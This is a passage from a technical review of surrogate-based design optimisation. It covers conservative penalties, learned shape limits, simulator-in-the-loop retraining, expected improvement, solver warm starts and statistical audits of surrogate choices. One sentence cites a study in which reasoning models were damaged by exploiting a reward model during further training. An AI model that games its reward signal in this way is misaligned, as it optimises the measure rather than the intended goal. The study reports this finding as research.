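Trabucco and colleagues warn that too small an α may not make the predictions cautious, while too large an α keeps the optimiser from leaving the data. They therefore adjust α automatically during training to keep the gap between the two averages below a chosen limit. Rescaling the objectives let them use one limit for all tasks with continuous variables and another for all tasks with discrete ones. The final search starts from the best training design and takes 50 steps, the same number as in training,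 because the penalty may not have lowered the predictions for designs farther away.

The method was tested on seven tasks, including the design of proteins, robot bodies and superconducting materials, with an ordinary network with two hidden layers as the surrogate. It had the best result on four tasks and scored 1.16 times as high overall as the best earlier method. Under certain assumptions, the surrogate provably does not overestimate unfamiliar designs close to the training data, but the proof doesn't cover designs far from it.

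Later researchers have adapted the penalty to other surrogates. *Conservative quantum offline model-based optimization* (2025) added it to a surrogate designed for quantum computers, including a version with a quantum graph neural network whose edges represent links between design variables. The penalty consistently improved the trade-off between how useful the new designs were and how much they differed from old ones. The result is encouraging, but this graph network is very different from one that passes messages across the mesh of a wing.

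Other researchers have questioned how much caution is useful. *Towards Universal Offline Black-Box Optimization via Learning Language Model Embeddings* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that existing offline methods need enough past results for every new task. A penalty can't supply those results when they are missing. In reinforcement learning, many planners subtract an uncertainty penalty from the rewards in their learned model. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) reviews these methods and proposes one that works without the penalty.

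Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, found that caution can backfire. They trained reasoning models on a fixed dataset with different amounts of caution, then continued the training against a reward model. The more cautious the first stage was, the more the models were damaged by exploiting the reward model in the second. This held across the three conditions they tested, and they recommend a moderate level of caution. Their result concerns training that continues after the cautious stage, so it isn't evidence against caution when an engineer stops there and builds the design.

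### Learned limits on shape

An engineer could also limit the search to realistic shapes, but realism is hard to write as a formula. *Flow-Corrected Shape Optimization* (Seiler, Talabot and colleagues, 2026) used a generative model trained on car shapes. The model represents each car with 2,048 numbers, and most combinations of those numbers don't produce a realistic car.

The surrogate was a graph neural network that predicted the air pressure at every point of the car's surface mesh. The method alternates between two stages. It first changes the 2,048 numbers for 20 steps to reduce the predicted drag. It then mixes the result, z, with random noise, ε:

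z′ = 0.8z + 0.2ε.

A second network, trained on real cars to turn noise into a car, then removes the noise, which pulls the shape back towards the cars it was trained on. This step also uses the drag reached in the first stage as a target, so that the correction does not undo the improvement. In a similar task of making chairs smaller, 30 per cent of the chairs did not reach the required size within the time allowed without such a target.

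Seiler and colleagues compared their method with others that use the generative model in different ways. Each method had to cut the predicted drag by 30 per cent, and they then ran 20 cars per method in OpenFOAM, a standard airflow simulator. Few tests of a graph neural network let an optimiser change a whole three-dimensional car in thousands of ways and then check the resulting designs in a simulator.

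| Method | Drag reduction in the simulator | Average surrogate error in drag coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Seiler and colleagues: alternate between improving and correcting | 17.35% | 0.041 |
| SGO: penalise unlikely shapes | 19.27% | 0.045 |
| FMG: guide the noise removal towards low drag | 20.63% | 0.052 |
| ICTM: guide it with extra terms for realism | 20.98% | 0.049 |
| D-Flow: adjust the noise that produces the car | 14.47% | 0.061 |

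All the methods reduced the true drag, but by much less than the surrogate predicted. Seiler and colleagues attribute part of the gap to friction, which the simulator includes and the surrogate leaves out. If friction stayed the same while pressure drag fell by 30 per cent, it would have to make up about 42 per cent of the original drag to explain the whole gap for their own method. But they justify leaving friction out by calling it negligible for cars, so most of the gap is probably surrogate error, even with the correction.

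Three of the rival methods achieved larger true reductions, but Seiler and colleagues judge the resulting cars invalid because many had over-smoothed bodies or wheels merged into the chassis. With 20 cars per method and no error bars, the differences of two to four percentage points could also be partly chance.

The simulator confirmed that the smooth cars had less drag, so they are not surrogate exploitation in the usual sense. The objective didn't require wheels. Shapes also broke down in the chair task, where a program estimated the volume directly from the shape, so there was no surrogate of the physics to exploit. In both tasks the learned limit partly made up for missing requirements. An engineer who knew those requirements could state them directly, for example as a minimum wheel size and cabin volume, and leave the optimiser free to change everything else.

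Realism was measured by comparing the optimised cars with existing ones. The proposed method scored best, but a practical car with a truly new shape would score badly.

### What the limits exclude

The cost of any limit on the search can be written as part of the regret. Let b be the best design of all, c the best design that the limit allows, and a the design that the optimiser chooses. Then

f(b) − f(a) = [f(b) − f(c)] + [f(c) − f(a)].

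The first bracket is the value lost because the limit excludes the best design. It can only grow as the limit gets tighter. The second is the value lost to the surrogate's errors on the allowed designs. A tighter limit usually reduces this loss.

In the straight-line example, the surrogate always favours the largest x that the limit allows. The table gives the true value of that choice for each of the two objectives that fit the simulator results:

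| Largest x allowed | True value if the objective falls | True value if it rises |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 3.0 | −3.00 | 5.00 |

A limit at x = 1 is optimal in one case and 4 short of optimal in the other. The right limit therefore depends on how bad a failure would be. An engineer who can easily discard a poor design might accept a looser limit than one who has to build whatever the search returns.

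Good designs can lie far from the training data. In the one airfoil search that Lei and colleagues examined closely, a strict distance limit would have excluded the best designs.

An engineer can use old results to estimate how readily the limit would exclude good designs. With 1,000 simulated wings, they could train the surrogate on the worst 800, set the limit from those, and count how many of the best 200 it would exclude. If it excluded most of them, it would probably exclude the next improvement too. However, the test can't include a kind of wing that nobody has simulated.

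## Using the simulator to check and correct the surrogate

Penalties and limits make an optimiser avoid unfamiliar designs, including the good ones. Running the simulator on an unfamiliar design shows whether the surrogate's prediction was right. If some simulator runs are possible during the search, an engineer can use them to correct the surrogate, to replace its predictions, or to measure how far to trust the designs chosen with it.

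### Search, rerun and retrain

In the simplest method, the engineer repeatedly trains a surrogate, searches it for designs with high predictions, runs the simulator on those designs and adds the results to the training data. The GNoME crystal search worked this way. Exploitation becomes useful here because the search finds designs that the surrogate overestimates, and training on the simulator's results then lowers those predictions.

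The surrogate has to be able to fit the new results. In the straight-line example, the search picks x = 3, where the line predicts 3.17 and the simulator returns −3. A surrogate that joined neighbouring results with straight segments would then predict falling values beyond x = 1, so the next search would find the true best design at x = 1. But if the engineer refits a single straight line to the 1,000 earlier runs and the new one, its slope falls only from 1 to about 0.83. The search picks x = 3 again, and a second run there adds no information.

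*Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues, 2025) applies the loop to a much harder problem. These detectors use lasers and mirrors to measure tiny distortions of space from events such as black-hole mergers. The Finesse simulator computes the smallest distortion a design could detect at each frequency, and the light power on every component, which must stay below a limit. Changing one mirror can change the sensitivity by several orders of magnitude.

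The surrogate was a transformer that did not use message passing. It took the detector as a graph, with each input token describing two neighbouring components and the mirrors between them. The researchers first trained it on a million random designs, fewer than 5 per cent of which kept within the power limits. In each of five rounds, they then followed the surrogate's gradient from 200,000 starting designs, saved five designs from each path, ran these million new designs in Finesse and retrained the surrogate on all the data collected so far. The saved designs came from early, middle and late in each search, so the new data covered the optimiser's path as well as its endpoint.

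For comparison, they optimised 256 designs directly in Finesse for five days. The table gives the best sensitivity for detectors of three sizes, where a smaller number is better:

| Adjustable parameters | Direct search: simulator runs | Direct search: best after 5 days | Loop: simulator runs | Loop: best | Loop: total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 561 million | 2.3 × 10⁻²⁴ | 6.6 million | 1.1 × 10⁻²³ | 9 hours |
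| 85 | 189 million | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ | 6.6 million | 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴ | 16 hours |
| 169 | 95 million | 1.7 × 10⁻²¹ | 6.6 million | 7.9 × 10⁻²⁴ | 26 hours |

The loop reached 10⁻²² for the largest detector in under seven and a half hours, a level the direct search never reached. But for the smallest detector, the direct search found a design almost five times as sensitive as the loop's.

Much of the difference comes from gradients. Finesse doesn't supply them, so the direct optimiser had to estimate each slope with a separate run. With 169 parameters, each step took 170 runs and more than three minutes. With the surrogate, a step for 20,000 designs at once took under 0.3 seconds. The direct search was therefore a weak baseline on the large detectors, and a method that needs no gradients might have done better. The loop also used GPUs on top of the same 256 CPU cores. All the detectors had a fixed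 layout and few kinds of component, and Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues say that matching the best known designs would take more layouts and more kinds of component.

### Choosing the next run

Few engineers can run a simulator a million times per round. If they can run it only a few dozen times, the design with the highest prediction may not be the most useful one to simulate. Bayesian optimisation chooses designs using both the prediction and its uncertainty.

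Its best-known score is expected improvement, which Jones, Schonlau and Welch (1998), in *Efficient Global Optimization of Expensive Black-Box Functions*, made the basis of a complete search method. Let f_best be the best simulator result so far, f̂ a Gaussian process's prediction for a new design and s its standard error. The method treats the design's unknown true value as normally distributed, with mean f̂ and standard deviation s. If the run returns less than f_best, the engineer keeps the old design, so the improvement is zero. The average improvement is

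EI = (f̂ − f_best)Φ(z) + sφ(z), where z = (f̂ − f_best)/s.

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and φ(z) is the height of that variable's bell curve at z. This version is for maximising, whereas the original paper minimises, which reverses the sign of the difference.

Suppose the best result so far is 1.0 and the engineer can run one of two candidates:

| Candidate | Prediction | Standard error | z | Chance of an improvement | Expected improvement |
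|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1 | 0.05 | 2.0 | 98% | 0.100 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 42% | 0.153 |

The engineer runs B, although candidate A is almost certain to bring a small gain. B will probably be worse than the current best, but if it is better, the gain will average 0.36.

A would rank first, by 1.05 to 0.40, under the cautious score from offline optimisation, which is the prediction minus one standard error. The two rules treat uncertainty in opposite ways because a bad choice wastes only one run if the simulator checks it, but could waste a whole wing if the engineer builds it.

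Jones and colleagues start with about ten simulator runs per design variable, spread evenly over the range. They fit a Gaussian process and check it by predicting each result from the others. If the model passes, they simulate the design with the highest expected improvement, refit the model and repeat. The search stops when no design has an expected improvement above 1 per cent of the best value so far.

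On a standard test function with six variables, this rule stopped the search after 84 runs, when the best value was still 1.9 per cent from the true optimum. Getting within 1 per cent took 121 runs. Jones and colleagues say the search stopped too early because the standard errors ignore uncertainty in the model's fitted settings, which makes them somewhat too small, and because expected improvement counts the gain from only one more run. Requiring the search to meet the stopping rule twice in a row reduced the final error to 0.6 per cent.

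Expected improvement fails more safely than an offline penalty when the stated uncertainty is too small. Wing D in the ensemble example had a mean prediction of 3.1, a tiny spread and a true value of 0.5. With a current best of 1.0, its expected improvement is about 2.1, so the engineer would simulate it at once and find the error. Underestimates are harder to find. If every member of an ensemble gives an excellent wing nearly the same low score, its expected improvement is close to zero, and the engineer may never simulate it. The ResNet's low scores for the graph network's landscapes were errors of this kind.

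### Loops with graph neural networks

Graph networks need some other source of uncertainty, such as an ensemble. In *Mesh-Native Physics-Informed Graph Surrogates for TCAD-in-the-Loop Design Space Exploration*, Popryho, Sadeghi and Partin-Vaisband (2026) used an ensemble to choose simulator runs for a type of transistor. Each run can take minutes to hours. Their graph network works on the simulator's mesh and predicts three electrical quantities at every node, so the ensemble's disagreement shows where in the device the predictions are uncertain. The researchers started with 147 training designs and added 53 more, mostly for the device sizes on which the ensemble disagreed most.

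This rule selects uncertain designs whether or not they might be good, so it improves the surrogate in general rather than the search for one optimum. *Cool Graphs* (2026) uses the same rule for tiny quantum refrigerators. In each of 32 cycles, its program draws 10,000 new candidates and simulates the 500 with the most uncertain predictions. The paper compares this with Bayesian optimisation on the same budget of 16,000 runs, but the graph network starts with 28,000 earlier examples, while each Gaussian process starts with 12 and uses at most 300 results at a time.

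Another rule is to simulate the cases with the most extreme predictions. *A Surrogate Model for Variation-Aware Clock-Mesh Analysis and Design-Space Exploration* (2026) applies a graph network to the wiring that carries a chip's timing signal. Small manufacturing variations make the signal reach some parts of the chip later than others. The program searches for the variations that the network predicts will cause the largest gap between the earliest and latest arrivals, simulates them and retrains the network on the results. Retraining only on extreme cases could make predictions for ordinary ones worse, so the program leaves the main graph encoder unchanged and adjusts only some small added layers.

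### Starting the solver from the surrogate's prediction

A simulator usually starts with a rough guess of the flow and improves it step by step until it satisfies the governing equations. A surrogate that predicts the whole flow can supply a better first guess. Lei and colleagues used this method to correct the predictions of their surrogate, which had given poor airfoils and impossible drag values when used alone.

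They used a Newton–Krylov solver. If R(U) measures how badly a flow U violates the equations, each step finds a change s that would remove the violation if the equations were linear:

J s = −R(U), then U is replaced by U + λs.

J contains the slopes of R, and λ is a step length of at most 1. The "Krylov" part solves the first equation approximately, because J is far too large to invert.

The same method can find the square root of 2 by solving u² − 2 = 0. From a first guess of 1.5, three steps give an answer correct to more than ten decimal places. From a guess of 100, it takes about ten steps to get as close. Here a bad guess only adds steps, but with the equations of airflow it can also make the solver stall or fail.

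Lei and colleagues tested the combination on 16,399 cases with airfoils mostly unlike those in the training data. With at most about 12 seconds of solver time, 97 per cent of the cases met a strict limit on the remaining violation. The 95th-percentile drag error fell from 47 counts to 0.024. In a timing test of 200 cases, the median solver time was 5.8 times shorter than with the usual uniform starting flow.

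A surrogate that is too inaccurate to design with can still save time by giving the solver a starting point. Training on about 1,000 examples, 1 per cent of the full set, cut the median time to a solution from 10.1 seconds to 2.9, and training on the full set cut it to 1.8. In a test on three-dimensional wings with about 3.5 million mesh cells, which used a neural operator instead of the diffusion transformer, the typical speed-up was 5.2-fold. A graph network could in principle also provide the starting point, but it would have to predict the full flow rather than only drag, because the solver needs a value in every cell.

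### Correcting only the best four

In the design searches, correcting every candidate fixed most of the problems with using the surrogate alone. On the task with three speeds, the final airfoils had 14 counts less drag than those from the surrogate-only search and 0.3 counts less than those from a search with the ordinary solver. The corrected search was 6.7 times faster than the one with the ordinary solver. On the Mars task, all six corrected searches produced designs that passed a separate check with the ordinary solver, compared with four of six for the surrogate alone. Their average lift-to-drag ratio was 27.88, compared with 28.09 for searches that used only the ordinary solver.

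Lei and colleagues then saved more time by using the surrogate as a filter. The surrogate ranked the 32 new designs in each generation, and the solver corrected only the top four. Over a whole search, this reduced the number of corrected designs from 1,664 to 264.

| Task | Method | Speed-up over the ordinary solver | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three speeds | Correct every design | 6.7 | 0.3 counts less drag than the ordinary search |
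| Three speeds | Correct the top four | 17.3 | 2.7 counts more drag than correcting every design |
| Mars | Correct the top four | about 5.5 | Lift-to-drag ratio of 26.80 |

On the first task, the average search took 0.82 hours instead of 14.12. The filter makes the results somewhat worse because the surrogate sometimes ranks a good design too low for it to reach the solver. Overrating a bad design does much less harm, since only designs whose predictions the solver has corrected can become parents of the next generation or count as the best so far.

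These times don't include generating the surrogate's training data, which came from 99,569 simulated flows. If each simulation took about ten seconds on eight cores, as in the timing test, the whole set would take about 47 hours on the 48 cores used for a search. The top-four method would then need about four searches to save as much time as generating the data took.

### Proposing and certifying

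Ma and Zhao turn this practice into a general rule. A surrogate may propose designs in any way, and may even train on its own predictions, but every conclusion, such as which design is best, what its value is or when to stop, must come only from simulator results. They prove that if the error bars on those results are valid with 95 per cent probability, all the conclusions certified in this way are correct with at least that probability, however bad the surrogate is, although a bad surrogate can waste simulator runs.

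They also construct a case that shows what can happen without the rule. Two designs have true values of 0 and 1, but the surrogate predicts 1 and 0. A program averages the results for each design, counting every surrogate prediction as a result, and narrows its error bars as results accumulate. When it queries the surrogate repeatedly, the averages stay at 1 and 0 and the error bars shrink until they no longer overlap. The program then certifies the worse design without ever running the simulator.

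Ma and Zhao tested the rule on their gradient-boosting settings. When they used a random forest to propose settings and real training runs to choose between them, the search reached its target quality in 94 runs, compared with 204 for random proposals. A deliberately biased surrogate did worse than random proposals for most of the search, but the reported values were still true. When Ma and Zhao trusted the biased surrogate without checking, it predicted 0.43 for its choice, but the true value was 0.34.

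The rule guarantees the reported value of a design, but the design may still be far from the best one available. To certify the best of a fixed list of unrelated candidates, an engineer has to simulate every one, because any candidate without a result could be the best. Ma and Zhao prove that a surrogate can't reduce the number of runs in that case. It can save runs when the goal is to find designs above some standard, since the engineer can then ignore most candidates.

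### Auditing the choices

Sometimes an engineer wants to use a surrogate's choices without simulating each one. Ma and Zhao propose testing the surrogate first with an audit that imitates its use:

1. Draw a fresh pool of candidates, say 100.
2. Pick the one with the highest prediction.
3. Run the simulator on that candidate only.
4. Record a failure if the prediction was too high by more than a set tolerance.

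The engineer repeats this with new pools. If 299 rounds pass without a failure, the engineer can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, because at a true rate of 1 per cent the chance of passing them all would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5 per cent. With one failure, the engineer would need 473 rounds to reach the same conclusion. The size of the pool doesn't change these numbers, because each round already includes the effect of picking the top prediction.

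Checking random candidates is much less informative. Suppose the surrogate badly overestimates one candidate in 1,000. A check of 300 random candidates would miss the problem 74 per cent of the time. But 9.5 per cent of pools of 100 would contain at least one such candidate, and if those candidates have the highest predictions, the surrogate's choice fails that often. To guarantee a failure rate below 1 per cent in the worst case, the engineer would have to show that the surrogate badly overestimates no more than about one candidate in 10,000. That would take about 30,000 random checks without a failure, 100 times as many runs as the audit.

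Checks on random candidates can also reject a safe surrogate. In the tests, one cautious surrogate overestimated 4.8 per cent of random candidates by more than the tolerance, but none of the candidates it picked.

Another version of the audit sets a floor for the true values of future choices. The engineer audits 120 pools of 100 candidates and uses the 12th-lowest true value among the chosen candidates as the floor. With 95 per cent confidence, at most 20 per cent of later choices will fall below it. Ma and Zhao compared this with a common alternative that also used 120 simulator runs but measured the surrogate's errors on random candidates. The alternative was accurate for random candidates, but in the worst of 16 set-ups, 99 per cent of chosen candidates fell below its floor. Across the same set-ups, 4 to 15 per cent of choices fell below the audit's floor.

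Neither audit shows that the choice is close to the best candidate in its pool. Checking this requires a second simulator run in each round, on a fresh random candidate, to see whether it beats the choice by more than the tolerance. Any of the pool's 100 candidates could be a better one that was missed, so the engineer has to show that the failure rate per candidate is 100 times lower than the limit set for the whole pool. A limit of 10 per cent takes 5,990 runs even if no failure occurs, and a limit of 1 per cent would take about 60,000. Ma and Zhao prove that for every possible audit, the number of runs needed likewise grows in proportion to the pool size and in inverse proportion to the limit.

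Even the smaller audit is practical only for some simulators. For airfoils in XFOIL, 300 runs take about two and a half minutes. For the delta wings in ShapeBench, they would take 135,000 CPU-hours, half as many as it took to generate the surrogate's original training data.

### What screening with an audit saves

Ma and Zhao measured how many full training runs a surrogate saves in searching the public table of small neural networks for those in the top 1 per cent. With random draws, it takes 100 runs on average to find one. When a surrogate picked the most promising of every 100 candidates, about a quarter of the picks were in the top 1 per cent, so finding and confirming each one took about four runs, 25 times fewer than with random draws.

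That figure leaves out the 200 runs that trained the surrogate and the 120 that audited it. Including them makes the saving depend on how many designs the engineer needs:

| Good designs needed | Runs per design, all costs included | Saving over random draws |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84 | 1.2 times |
| 25 | 17 | 6 times |
| 100 | 7 | 14 times |
| 1,000 | 4 | 23 times |

Random draws are a weak baseline, and Ma and Zhao acknowledge that Bayesian optimisation, or another search that learns from its own results, could close part of the gap. None of the surrogates was a graph network, though the audit does not require a particular architecture.

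In this experiment, the engineer checked every chosen network with a real run, and so would have learned its value without an audit. An audit is more useful for deciding whether a long campaign is worth starting, or when the engineer plans to use some choices without checking them.

### When an audit expires

An audit is valid only for one trained surrogate and one source of candidates. Retraining the surrogate changes which candidates have the highest predictions, so the earlier audit no longer applies. Because a loop of searching and retraining produces a new surrogate every round, it may be best to audit only the final one.

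An audit also goes out of date when the candidates or the objective change. Ma and Zhao mixed more and more weak networks into the pools after an audit that allowed a failure rate of 20 per cent. Failures first exceeded that limit when about a fifth of the distribution had changed, and reached 27 per cent in the worst case. Repeating the audit with 120 new runs restored a valid floor in all 48 tests, and also worked in all 24 tests where the objective changed from accuracy on one set of images to accuracy on another. An engineer usually can't measure how much the candidates have changed, so Ma and Zhao recommend a new audit after any change.

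The audit also assumes that each pool is drawn independently from the same source. A gradient search has no pool, but an engineer could treat each complete search from a random starting design as one round and simulate the final design. The result would apply only to searches with the same settings and range of starting designs.

The choice of training runs affects how soon a surrogate can pass an audit. Ma and Zhao compared several ways of choosing which candidates to simulate for training, using artificial problems with one broad optimum and three smaller, misleading peaks. They applied the strictest audit, which tests whether the candidate chosen with the surrogate is close to the best in its pool. On the harder version of the problems, random selection needed 600 training runs before the surrogate could pass. Simulating only the candidates with the highest predictions needed 1,800, the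 most of any method. In some of those cases, the training runs stayed concentrated around a misleading peak and left the true optimum almost unexplored.

Ma and Zhao also tested surrogates whose only errors were overestimates. They started with perfect predictions, raised some by twice the tolerance, and then replaced predictions with true values until the surrogate passed again. Correcting the highest predictions first was now the better method. It took between 50 and 530 runs, while correcting random predictions had not repaired any of the surrogates after 6,400.
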